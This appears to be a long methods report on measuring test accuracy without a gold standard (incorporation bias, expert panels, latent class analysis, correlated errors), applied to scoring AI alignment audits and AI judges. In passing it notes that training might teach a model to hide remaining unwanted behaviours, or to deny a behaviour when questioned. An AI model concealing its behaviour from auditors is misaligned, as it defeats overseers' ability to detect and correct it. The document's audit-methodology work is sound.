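Incorporation bias can make even a useless test look good. Suppose the coin-tossing audit is the third vote in a two-of-three rule, alongside two real components. Whenever the real components disagree, the coin toss determines the label, so the audit is scored as correct. Its apparent sensitivity would be 76%.

The test for a protein called 14-3-3 is a medical example. The protein appears in the spinal fluid of many patients with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a rare brain disease that only an autopsy can confirm. Doctors diagnose living patients by a composite rule that requires rapidly progressing dementia, at least two of four clinical symptoms, and a positive result on at least one of three tests, including the one for 14-3-3. Measuring the 14-3-3 test's accuracy against this rule therefore means comparing the test partly with itself.

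Karch, Koch and colleagues (2016), in *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies*, measured the effect by simulation. They created 378 scenarios with different prevalences, accuracies and autopsy rates, and ran each 10,000 times with 5,000 patients. In every scenario, they set the correlation between the protein test and the composite at 0.8, the value in the records of the German reference centre for the disease.

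The protein test's specificity appeared up to 20 percentage points too high when judged against the composite. In the scenario that Karch and colleagues considered most realistic, its sensitivity and specificity both appeared about 5 points too high. In that scenario, the protein test wrongly flags 1,350 of the 4,500 patients without the disease. The composite also wrongly flags 400 of those 1,350, so those 400 errors count as correct results. If the two had erred independently, they would have shared only about 135 errors.

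The estimated sensitivity could be anywhere from 26 points too low to 24 points too high. It was too low when the protein test had a high true specificity, because the test then correctly cleared many healthy patients whom the composite had flagged, and each of these counted as a miss. A study with incorporation bias can therefore still underestimate a test's sensitivity if the reference's other errors are large enough.

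Using only autopsied patients removed the incorporation bias and left the sensitivity estimate almost unbiased, but it underestimated specificity by 7 to 24 points. In the simulation, as in practice, doctors requested autopsies more often when the protein test and the composite disagreed, so the autopsied patients included too many of the test's false positives. Karch and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity from autopsies alone, and specificity from autopsies where they exist and the composite otherwise.

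### True findings that the reference leaves out

Both incorporation bias and an incomplete reference have affected the evaluation of BenchGuard, a system for finding defects in AI benchmarks. A benchmark can reject correct answers if, for example, its instructions name one file and its reference solution uses another. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models search two scientific benchmarks for such defects.

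For the first, ScienceAgentBench, the reference was a list of 12 defects that BenchGuard had found and the benchmark's creators had confirmed. The five models together recovered 11 of the 12, and all 12 when they could also see programs written by an AI agent. The list could include only defects that BenchGuard had found, so these figures are weak evidence of how many it misses. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the list a set of confirmed discoveries.

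The second benchmark, BIXBench, had an independent reference, since experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks without BenchGuard and corrected 24 issues. The five models together identified 20 of these exactly, counting every issue that at least one model found, while the best single model identified 13. Requiring three models to agree lowered the total to 11, which illustrates the trade-off between an any-positive rule and a majority rule.

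The models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, and 272 of them matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues judged 24 of these 272 to be strong evidence of a real inconsistency that would change an answer, whereas an ordinary accuracy study would count all 272 as false alarms. The 24 findings described five separate problems, because several models reported the same ones. In one task, the reference solution silently removes two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models reported this, but the experts did not. Tu and colleagues suspect that the removal had a scientific reason that seemed obvious to the person who wrote the solution.

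Tu and colleagues describe the five problems as possible defects because the benchmark's creators have not confirmed them. Even if all five are real, the share of correct findings rises only from 29% to 35%. Most of the other unmatched findings were complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the models' environment already supplied. An audit's unmatched findings are therefore worth rechecking, but researchers shouldn't assume that the reference is wrong about most of them. Tu and colleagues also left the published scores unchanged, which avoided the bias of discrepant resolution.

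### How expert panels work

A composite applies the same rule to every patient, even when a doctor would have good reason to discount one of the results. In a panel diagnosis, two or more experts look at all the evidence about a patient and decide together. They can interpret each result in light of the others, but another panel might decide differently.

The 2013 systematic review *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* examined 81 studies that had used panels, mostly for psychiatric, heart and lung diseases. Among the studies that reported panel size, 75% had panels of only two or three members. According to the review, this is low, since researchers convene panels because the diagnosis is difficult. Panels reached their decisions in 17 ways. Joint discussion was three times as common as combining members' separate verdicts.

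In 83% of the studies, the report left out information needed to repeat the procedure. Only 21% reported how reproducible the panel's decisions were, although a panel can easily check this by reassessing some patients without seeing its first decisions.

Only 31% of the studies withheld the index test's result from the panel. Experts who know the result may give it too much weight, and knowing it can also change how they examine the other evidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that people who know the index test was positive may search the reference images more carefully for disease.

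Withholding the index test result has a drawback too, because the result may contain real information and the panel may make more mistakes without it. Two of the 81 studies addressed this with staged unblinding, in which the panel made a diagnosis without the result, then saw it and made a second diagnosis. The difference between the two diagnoses shows how much the result influenced the panel.

### Three kinds of evidence about one cause

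A developer investigating an unplanned behaviour might have three components:

- A training-data search is positive if the suspected source contains far more examples of the behaviour than comparable data do.
- A reward comparison is positive if the suspected reward gives higher scores to answers that show the behaviour than to other answers to the same task.
- A retraining run is positive if removing the suspected cause at least halves the frequency of the behaviour.

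OpenAI had the first two kinds of evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblins in ordinary ChatGPT responses, but no retraining run. The reward would count as a true cause under an any-positive or two-of-three rule, but would have no label under an all-positive rule until someone did the retraining.

The all-positive rule would reject causes that can't pass every check, although it looks safest. For example, the misplaced user messages in AuditBench were a fault in the training data, so a comparison of rewards might well have found nothing. The any-positive rule can accept false causes, since a reward can favour a playful style without causing the particular habit under investigation.

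Retraining should therefore count for more than the other two. One possible rule is to retrain only if the search or the reward comparison is positive, and to accept the cause only if retraining confirms it. As an invented example, suppose that the search and the reward comparison each have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, that retraining has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and that the errors of all three are unrelated. Of the 1,000 candidates, 334 would need retraining, and the rule would accept about 164 true causes and one or two false ones. Measured against this rule, a perfect audit would appear to have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 96%.

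Hundreds of retraining runs are realistic only for small models or for short final stages of training. Retraining only the candidates on which the audit and the cheaper checks disagree is discrepant resolution, and would inflate the audit's score. A developer with a smaller budget should instead choose which candidates to retrain without looking at the audit's answers, or include a random sample of those on which the audit and the checks agree.

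The audit may also use one of the methods combined in the reference. If the audit searches the training data, a reference that includes such a search will tend to share the audit's mistakes. The organisers could leave the search out of the reference for that audit, or at least report the score with and without it.

### A panel for AI audits

A panel of experts could identify causes that a fixed rule misses, such as two rewards that would each have produced the behaviour alone. The retraining check wrongly rules out both, but experts who see that the behaviour disappears when both rewards are removed can recognise them as causes.

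Such a panel should have at least three members, and an odd number if they vote. One should know how the developer trained the model, and another should know how to design retraining experiments. At least one should come from outside the company, because insiders may overlook what seems obvious to them, as the experts on BIXBench perhaps did. Nobody who built the audit should be on the panel.

The members would receive a file in the same format for every candidate cause, with example conversations, the frequency of the behaviour, and the results of the three checks. They should not see the audit's verdicts or know which candidates it proposed, so the organisers would have to mix its proposals with plausible ones from other sources and write them all in the same style. The developer must also search the data equally thoroughly for every candidate, because an attentive reader could otherwise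 tell from the amount of evidence in a file that the audit had proposed that cause.

Each member would first write down a probability that the candidate is a cause under the study's cut-off. The members would then discuss the case and agree on a joint probability. The organisers could afterwards show them the audit's answer and record any change of mind, but the main score should use the verdict they gave before seeing it. The organisers could also mix in some equally well-written explanations that they know to be false, to test whether members change their minds because of good evidence or out of deference.

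The panel members also need a rule for turning a probability into a label. Accepting every cause that is more likely than not would be too lenient. A perfect audit's apparent sensitivity equals the share of accepted causes that are true. If the panel accepts causes that it considers 80% likely on average, and its probabilities are accurate, even a perfect audit will have an apparent sensitivity of only 80%.

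A stricter rule would label a candidate true at 95% or above, false at 5% or below, and unresolved in between. The organisers should keep the unresolved cases in the analysis, because these may also be the hardest ones for the audit. They can use them to calculate the best and worst possible scores. Suppose the panel labels 30 causes true and leaves 10 unresolved, and the audit accepts 24 of the 30 and 6 of the 10. Its sensitivity on the resolved causes is 80%. If the 6 accepted unresolved causes are true and the other 4 are false, its overall sensitivity is 30 / 36, or 83%. If the 6 are false and the other 4 are true, it is 24 / 34, or 71%.

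## Latent class analysis with no reference standard

Composite references and expert panels still produce a label that researchers treat as the truth. Latent class analysis needs no such label, because it estimates the accuracy of several tests at once from how often they agree. If three auditing methods accept the same candidate causes much more often than they would by chance, something must be making them agree. If it is the truth about each cause, researchers can use the amount of agreement to estimate how accurate each method is.

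The model assumes that the cases fall into two hidden groups, or latent classes, which researchers interpret as the true causes and the false ones. Each method has one sensitivity and one specificity, and its errors within a class are unrelated to the other methods' errors. With *p* for the prevalence, the probability that methods 1 and 2 both accept a cause is

P(1+, 2+) = *p* × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − *p*) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

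The first term covers the true causes and the second covers the false ones. Every other combination of results has a similar formula. Researchers then look for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that make the observed combinations most probable.

### From agreement to accuracy

Even methods that guess will sometimes agree, so what matters is agreement beyond chance. The covariance measures this. It is the share of cases that both methods accept, minus the share they would both accept if their results were unrelated:

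cov₁₂ = P(1+, 2+) − P(1+) × P(2+)

Under the model, this simplifies to

cov₁₂ = *p* × (1 − *p*) × J₁ × J₂

where J is again Youden's index, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The covariance is zero if either method is guessing, and it grows as the methods become more accurate.

The results of two methods are not enough to determine how accurate each method is. Suppose that 20% of the candidate causes are true and that both methods have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, so that J is 0.6. Each method then accepts 32% of the causes, and both accept 16%. By chance they would both accept 10.24%, so the covariance is 0.0576. But other combinations of accuracies and the share of true causes would produce exactly the same figures.

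| Prevalence | Method 1 (sensitivity, specificity) | Method 2 (sensitivity, specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% |
| 50% | 56%, 92% | 56%, 92% |
| 32% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 76% |

The last row gives the results an ordinary accuracy study would report if it used method 1 as a gold standard. Walter and Irwig mention that it is tempting to treat a senior clinician as a gold standard, at least when the other observers are students.

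Auditing more cases would not help, because all three explanations predict the same results. The model is not identifiable, meaning that more than one set of values would fit the results even of an unlimited sample. Romeijn and Williamson (2018) point out in *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* that if a researcher starts from a prior, the answer will depend on that prior no matter how much data they collect.

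A third method makes the model identifiable. If it is as accurate as the other two, 1,250 cases would on average give these results:

| Methods that accept the cause | Cases | True causes | False causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 136 | 128 | 8 |
| Two | 192 | 96 | 96 |
| One | 408 | 24 | 384 |
| None | 514 | 2 | 512 |
| Total | 1,250 | 250 | 1,000 |

The researchers know which methods accepted each cause, but they cannot see the last two columns. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas that recover the accuracies from what the researchers can see. The calculation starts with the three covariances, which are all 0.0576 here. Multiplying the two that involve method 1 and dividing by the third cancels J₂ and J₃:

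cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃ = *p* × (1 − *p*) × J₁²

This still has two unknowns, *p* and J₁. The prevalence comes from the agreement among all three methods at once. Let *T* be the three-way counterpart of the covariance:

*T* = P(1+, 2+, 3+) − P(1+, 2+) × P(3+) − P(1+, 3+) × P(2+) − P(2+, 3+) × P(1+) + 2 × P(1+) × P(2+) × P(3+)

Under the model, *T* equals *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − 2*p*) × J₁ × J₂ × J₃. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the covariances removes every J:

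V = *T* / √(cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ × cov₂₃) = (1 − 2*p*) / √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

V is zero when half of the causes are true, and it increases as true causes become rarer. Pepe and Janes found it intriguing that the prevalence estimate depends on this one quantity. V can be understood as the skewness of the hidden condition, a standard measure of how lopsided a distribution is.

In the example, all three methods accept 136 of the 1,250 causes, or 10.88%. This gives *T* = 0.0207 and V = 1.5, and therefore

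*p* = ½ ± √(¼ − 1 / (4 + V²)) = 0.5 ± 0.3

The prevalence is either 20% or 80%. The second solution swaps the names of the two classes and gives every method a sensitivity and specificity of 20%. Researchers can rule it out by assuming that the methods do better than guessing. With a prevalence of 20%, J₁² is 0.0576 / 0.16, or 0.36, so J₁ is 0.6. The sensitivity is the share of causes that the method accepts plus (1 − *p*) × J₁, which is 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 80%. The false positive rate is 0.32 − 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%.

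The model also gives each cause a probability of being true. The probability is 94% (128 / 136) if all three methods accept the cause, 50% if two do, and 6% if only one does. A two-of-three rule would label all 192 causes in the second row true, although half of them are false. Latent class analysis instead counts each as half a true cause and half a false one.

With four or more methods, analysts usually search for the solution with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with a guess at the accuracies and uses it to calculate the probability that each case is true. It then recalculates the accuracies, using the probabilities as fractional labels, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

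### Two methods in two populations

Researchers with only two tests can use a second population instead of a third test. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that this works if the two populations have different prevalences and each test is equally accurate in both. The table compares the number of unknowns with the number of free frequencies, meaning the observed shares that can vary independently. Two tests have four combinations of results, but only three of the shares are free because all four add up to 100%.

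| Design | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations, same accuracy in both | 6 | 6 |
| Two tests, two populations, different accuracy | 10 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in two populations, the second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its prevalence. The share of people who test positive is 1 − Sp + *p* × J, so the difference between a test's positive rates in the two populations is J times the difference in prevalence. The two tests' differences and the covariance between the tests in each population narrow the six unknowns to two mirror-image solutions.

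Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population was 555 people studied in a school district in the southern United States, and the other was 1,322 people studied at a sanatorium in Missouri. The method estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the first population and 71.7% in the second. It estimated a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3% for the Mantoux test, and 96.9% and 98.4% for the Tine test.

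Hui and Walter checked the sensitivities against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by bacterial culture. The tests had detected 97.0% and 96.7% of these patients, very close to the estimates. However, the patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and they could not be used to check specificity. Hui and Walter also wrote that the tests' errors should be independent if the tests have unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests fit that description poorly.

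The assumption that a test is equally accurate in both populations is hard to defend for audits. Sheshadri and colleagues found with AuditBench that models that learned a behaviour from documents are easier to audit than models that learned it from conversations. If researchers used these two kinds of model as their two populations, the estimates could be badly wrong.

Suppose two auditing methods each have a specificity of 80% in both groups, but a sensitivity of 80% in the first group and 50% in the second. The prevalence is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second. Hui and Walter's method would then estimate a sensitivity of 84%, which is higher than the true value in either group. It would also estimate a specificity of 76% and a prevalence of 4% in the second group. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake, because six unknowns can fit six frequencies exactly.

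The error comes from treating the hard group as if it had few true cases. The results look similar whether the methods miss many true cases or there are few to find. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) reports a related pattern in simulations, where the estimated sensitivity was biased towards its value in the population with the highest prevalence, because that population supplied most of the data on diseased animals or people. It also reports that the estimates become imprecise when the two prevalences are close.

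Researchers could split the cases in a way less likely to affect accuracy. In an audit study, they could give some behaviours two candidate causes each and others five, which would change the share of true causes. But if they fill the longer lists with weaker candidates, the methods will reject those more easily, and specificity will differ between the groups. To avoid this, they would need to write all the candidates first and then assign them to short and long lists at random.

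Researchers can also create the second population by an intervention. Romeijn and Williamson imagine psychologists who measure fear and loathing in the same people before and after a treatment for depression. The treatment lowers the prevalence of depression by an unknown amount, and the two sets of results together provide six frequencies for estimating six unknowns. Auditors could test models before and after a training stage meant to remove unwanted behaviours. But the intervention must not change how the tests relate to the condition, and this kind of training might also teach a model to hide the behaviours that remain.

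### Why counting is not enough

Having as many frequencies as unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, say that many people believe it does, although Goodman had refuted this in 1974.

Some failures are easy to see. If Hui and Walter's two populations have the same prevalence, the three frequencies from the second repeat those from the first and add no information. In the three-method design, if one method does no better than chance, its covariances with the other two are zero. Only one useful covariance is left, and the calculation for either of the other methods divides zero by zero.

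A less obvious failure occurs when two tests with correlated errors are used in three populations. This design has nine frequencies and nine unknowns: three prevalences, two sensitivities, two specificities, and two error correlations, one among diseased people and one among healthy people. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) cites Jones and colleagues as having shown that the model is still not identifiable.

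This is because each population is a mixture of the same two groups, diseased and healthy people. If each set of test-result frequencies is plotted as a point, every population lies on the straight line between the point for the diseased group and the point for the healthy group. Researchers can see the line but not where those two points are on it. Adding a third population or more doesn't help locate them, because each new population is just another point on the same line.

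Software may return numbers that look precise and reasonable even when a model is not identifiable. Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, therefore advise researchers to check that a model is identifiable before fitting it. They also recommend restricting every test's J to values above zero, so that the program cannot switch between the mirror-image solutions.

An identifiable model can still be wrong. With three tests in one population, all seven frequencies are needed to estimate the model's seven unknowns, so none are left to check whether the tests' errors are independent. A fourth test gives 15 frequencies for nine unknowns, which allows some checks. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 medical studies and found that most assumed two classes with independent errors within each. Many reported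 nothing that would let a reader check the model's assumptions or performance.

### What the hidden class means

The most serious objection to latent class analysis is that the class it finds may not be the target condition. The model divides cases into the two groups that best explain the agreement among the tests. Researchers then label one group "diseased", although the calculation uses no definition of the disease.

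Pepe and Janes demonstrate the problem using three hearing tests given to 666 subjects. The subjects also had a gold-standard hearing assessment, so Pepe and Janes could compare the model's estimates with the truth.

| | Latent class analysis | Gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Test 1 (sensitivity, specificity) | 84%, 87% | 66%, 60% |
| Test 2 (sensitivity, specificity) | 76%, 87% | 62%, 64% |
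| Test 3 (sensitivity, specificity) | 90%, 69% | 75%, 46% |

The model made three poor tests look accurate. It estimated a 99% probability of impairment for the 207 subjects who were positive on all three tests, but only 63% of them were impaired. For the 162 who were negative on all three, it estimated a probability below 1%, but 23% of them were impaired.

The covariance between the first two tests was 0.111. By the covariance formula, hearing impairment would account for only about 0.017 of that, given the tests' true accuracies and the true prevalence. The rest came from errors that the tests had in common. The model attributed that agreement to accuracy, so its "impaired" class was closer to "people who tend to test positive on these tests".

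The same thing can happen when each test works well but the tests measure something slightly different from the condition of interest. Denwood and colleagues give the example of intestinal worm infection. One test counts worm eggs in a stool sample, and another detects the parasite's DNA in the sample. Both depend on adult worms in the gut, so the hidden class is people with adult worms. An infected person whose worms are still immature would belong to the other class, so missing that infection would not lower the tests' estimated sensitivity.

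Denwood and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram that starts with the target condition, passes through the biological processes it sets off, and ends with the test results. The hidden class is usually the last point that all the tests have in common, and it may differ from the target condition. For example, the recent study *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* combined urine microscopy, a genital PCR test and a visual examination of the cervix, which it described as measures of complementary signs of infection with one parasite. Their common source may be the infection in general, whereas the target condition is disease in the genital tract.

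The diagram also provides the best reply to the objection. If researchers know what each test responds to, they can choose tests whose only common source is the target condition. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, a study of tuberculosis outside the lungs, favours latent class analysis over composite references for a similar reason, which is that the model can incorporate what researchers know about each test.

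Pepe and Janes later moved closer to this position. In their 2005 working paper, they concluded that one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as scientific. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they instead called for careful justification, based on a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the test results arise. This seems the better conclusion, because the hearing example shows that the method can fail badly, but it would not fail in this way with tests whose errors have separate origins.

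A study of audits would need the same kind of justification. If all three methods question the model, the hidden class may be explanations the model readily gives for its behaviour. If all three search the training data, it may be causes with many matching examples in the data. Neither is the same as causes whose removal would at least halve the behaviour. It would be better to combine a method that reads the training data, one that inspects the model's internal activity, and one that changes the training of a small copy of the model. These methods have little in common except the cause, though they could still share some errors.

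Researchers could also check the class directly by retraining for a random sample of the cases. In the earlier example, about 94% of the causes that all three methods accept should be true. If retraining confirmed only 63%, as the gold standard did for the hearing tests, a sample of 20 or 30 would probably show that something was wrong.

### Ranking models with imperfect judges

Researchers sometimes need only a ranking, which requires weaker assumptions than estimating every accuracy. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied when AI judges can correctly rank other language models by grading their answers, given that nobody has the correct grades.

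In the easiest case, one judge marks each answer right or wrong. As with AuditBench's judge, if it does better than guessing and its error rates are the same for every model, its errors don't change the models' order, so ranking them doesn't require knowing its accuracy. But a measured lead of 5 points could reflect a true difference of 6 points or 50, depending on the judge's J.

Vossler and colleagues use the term strong constancy for the assumption that a judge is equally accurate on every model. This is Hui and Walter's assumption with models in place of populations. For judges that may favour their own answers, they also consider a weaker version, in which a judge's accuracy may differ only when it grades itself. The ranking can still be recovered from right-or-wrong marks under this version if there are at least two judges and four models.

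With three or more grades, even strong constancy is not enough to determine which of two models is better. Suppose a judge grades answers from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). It gives 30% of model A's answers a 1, 30% a 2 and 40% a 3. For model B, the shares are 10%, 75% and 15%. If the judge is always right, A has the higher average, 2.10 against 2.05. But if the judge gives a 2 to a third of the answers that deserve a 1, and is otherwise right, the true averages are 1.95 for A and 2.00 for B. Both possibilities fit the grades equally well, and grading more answers would not show which is true. Vossler and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of judges.

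They draw the problem as a triangle, or simplex, whose corners represent always receiving a 1, always a 2 or always a 3 from the judge. Each graded model is a point inside the triangle, positioned by the proportion of each mark it received. The marks the judge typically gives to answers that deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3 set the corners of a smaller triangle around those points. Many smaller triangles can enclose the same points, so the marks alone do not show which one is correct. With two grades, the triangle becomes a line, and the order of the points along it cannot change as long as the judge does better than guessing.

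Vossler and colleagues then built a Bayesian method that uses priors to express doubt about the judges. One prior sets how much a judge's behaviour may vary between models, and another sets how well judges are assumed to tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers can vary each prior and see whether the ranking changes.

They tried this on five benchmarks. On three of these, they used two deliberately modest judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to grade 19 models. Changing the prior on judge quality hardly affected any of the rankings. Allowing the judges' accuracy to vary strongly between models also made little difference on GPQA, MT-Bench and SummEval, where the new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the originals. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which contains hard mathematics problems, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro. The judges marked MMLU-Pro answers only as right or wrong,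 so a ranking can change when the judges' accuracy varies even if they use just two grades.

The method's main advantage was that it represented uncertainty more accurately. A 95% interval should contain a model's true rank about 95% of the time. The table compares the method with an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the questions but does not account for uncertainty about the judges.

| Benchmark | Bayesian intervals that contained the true rank | Bootstrap intervals that contained the true rank |
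|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 89% | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 100% | 47% |
| Omni-MATH | 74% | 37% |
| SummEval | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench | 100% | 100% |

Even the Bayesian intervals were too narrow on Omni-MATH. The "true" ranks there are also less certain, because they came from AI judges that regraded the answers with access to a reference solution. The rankings themselves improved only a little. Vossler and colleagues write that their method consistently achieved higher correlations with the true ranking, but in their own results the bootstrap did slightly better on GPQA and another standard method did slightly better on SummEval.

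These results apply to comparisons of auditing tools if an AI judge decides whether each tool found the behaviour. Yes-or-no verdicts are safer here than a partial-credit scale, provided the judge is equally accurate for every tool.

### Steps towards audits

No published alignment audit seems to have used latent class analysis to score its methods. A related use appears in *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system whose "alignment audit" checks whether recommended items match a user's request. To test an AI judge of these matches, the researchers collected three independent human ratings for each of 300 request-item pairs. All three ratings agreed for only 118 pairs. A further rater settled most of the rest, and the main analysis used the settled labels. The researchers also fitted a latent class model to the original ratings as an exploratory check, but did not use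 it to change the labels.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, take a different approach to missing labels when looking for models whose developers have made them evasive or one-sided on certain subjects. Because there is no neutral answer to use as a reference, they ask eight models and systems the same questions and measure how far each one's answers differ from the others'. One measure compares the meaning of the answers numerically, and the other uses AI judges to score signs such as refusal and slanted framing.

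Arbabi and Kerschbaum's framework can show that a model is unusual, but it does not estimate how often either of its two measures raises a false alarm. The measures could serve as two of the three methods in a latent class analysis, where each case is one model on one subject. Arbabi and Kerschbaum regard agreement between the measures as stronger evidence than either alone, since one relies on distances and the other on a written scoring guide. But both are applied to the same answers, so a model that is merely terse could be scored as evasive on both, and that shared mistake would make both measures appear accurate in a latent class analysis.

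## Tests that make the same mistakes

Latent class analysis made the three hearing tests look accurate because the tests tended to be wrong about the same people. Tests are conditionally dependent in this way when, among cases with the same true status, an error by one makes an error by another more likely. A few shared errors can change the estimates a lot, and the problem often doesn't show in the test results.

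### Where shared errors come from

Two tests may make the same mistakes because they work in the same way. Blood tests that look for antibodies all tend to miss a patient who has produced few of them. Similarly, two auditing methods that question a model will both fail if the model has learned to deny the behaviour they are meant to detect.

Tests that work in unrelated ways can still make the same mistakes if some cases are harder to classify than others. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that severe infections are often easier to detect, so different tests tend to find the severe cases and miss the mild ones. Among uninfected people, another parasite can cause false positives on several tests at once.

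*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) shows that the resulting covariance depends on how much each test's sensitivity differs between the easy and hard groups. If a share *q* of the true causes in an audit study are easy to find, then among the true causes

covariance = *q* × (1 − *q*) × (Se₁ easy − Se₁ hard) × (Se₂ easy − Se₂ hard)

In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. If two methods each had these success rates in a study with equal numbers of both groups, the covariance between their results would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.291 × 0.291, or about 0.021, even if their results were independent within each group.

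A shared judge can also link the errors of two methods. If an AI judge wrongly marks "the model is sycophantic" as a correct description of a habit of deferring to mistaken users, both methods will get credit for that answer when they give it. This happens only when the judge's errors depend on the case. A judge that errs at random, equally often on every case, makes both methods look less accurate but does not link their errors.

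### How shared errors raise the estimates

In the earlier example, 20% of the candidate causes were true, and three auditing methods each had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, which gives a Youden's index J of 0.6. Their errors were unrelated, and every pair of methods had a covariance of 0.0576.

Suppose now that methods 1 and 2 both err on 7% of cases instead of the 4% expected by chance, among true and false causes alike. Each method is as accurate as before, and the correlation between their errors is only 0.19. But their covariance rises by 0.03 to 0.0876. With the prevalence fixed at its true value of 20%, the formulas from the previous section give

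J₁² = (cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ / cov₂₃) / 0.16 = 0.0876 / 0.16, so J₁ = 0.74

J₃² = (cov₁₃ × cov₂₃ / cov₁₂) / 0.16 = 0.0379 / 0.16, so J₃ = 0.49

Method 2 also gets 0.74. The method with independent errors gets the lowest score because it agrees with the other two less than they agree with each other.

Researchers would normally have to estimate the prevalence too, which changes the figures but not the ranking:

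| | Truth | Estimate with prevalence fixed | Estimate with prevalence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| J of methods 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| J of method 3 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The estimates in the last column exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of results, so no amount of data from these three methods could reveal the mistake. The mistake also affects the labels for individual causes. When methods 1 and 2 accept a cause and method 3 rejects it, the model gives the cause an 80% probability of being true, but the correct figure is 37%.

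If all three methods shared errors to the same extent, they would all look better than they are. With the prevalence fixed at 20%, each would get a J of 0.74. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a genetic variant, likewise warns that positive correlation among all the tests would make both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

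### Modelling the shared errors

The most direct remedy is to add a covariance term for each pair of tests that may err together. The probability that methods 1 and 2 both accept a true cause becomes Se₁ × Se₂ + *c*, where *c* is their covariance among the true causes. A second term accounts for their covariance among the false causes. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* uses such terms for four algorithms that search hospital records. The researchers allowed the errors of one algorithm, which looks for diagnostic codes, to be related to those of two others.

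Each covariance term adds an unknown. Three methods in one population provide only enough free frequencies to estimate the model without these terms, so researchers who add two of them need a fourth method, a second population or informative priors. The terms also become unwieldy when three or more tests share errors.

A random-effects model describes the shared errors of many tests with fewer unknowns. It gives every case a hidden score *s*, drawn from a standard normal distribution, which represents how easy the case is. Among true causes, the sensitivity of method *j* for case *i* is

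Se*ᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × *sᵢ*))

α*ⱼ* sets the method's sensitivity for a case of average difficulty, and β*ⱼ* sets how strongly difficulty affects that sensitivity. If β*ⱼ* is zero for every method, the errors are independent. With a median sensitivity of 65% and a β of 1, a method's sensitivity ranges from about 48% to 78% across the middle half of cases by difficulty. A similar formula gives the specificity for false causes.

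This model, also known as a latent trait model, assumes that one hidden score explains all the shared errors. That may be too simple for an audit study in which methods 1 and 2 use the same investigating model while methods 3 and 4 use the same judge. A more flexible multivariate probit model gives each method its own hidden score for every case, and the method accepts the cause if its score is above zero. Each pair of methods can have its own correlation between scores. With five methods, there are ten correlations among the true causes and ten among the false ones. The latent trait model derives each set of ten from only five values of β.

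Another approach, the finite mixture, divides the true or false causes into further hidden groups, such as easy and hard ones. Erosheva and Joutard's *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* describes random effects and finite mixtures as the basis of several later methods.

### Models that fit equally well

Researchers have to choose among these models without seeing the errors. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal the mistake. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, cites earlier findings that random effects and finite mixtures are usually very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Few medical studies have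 more than ten tests, and an audit study is unlikely to have even ten methods.

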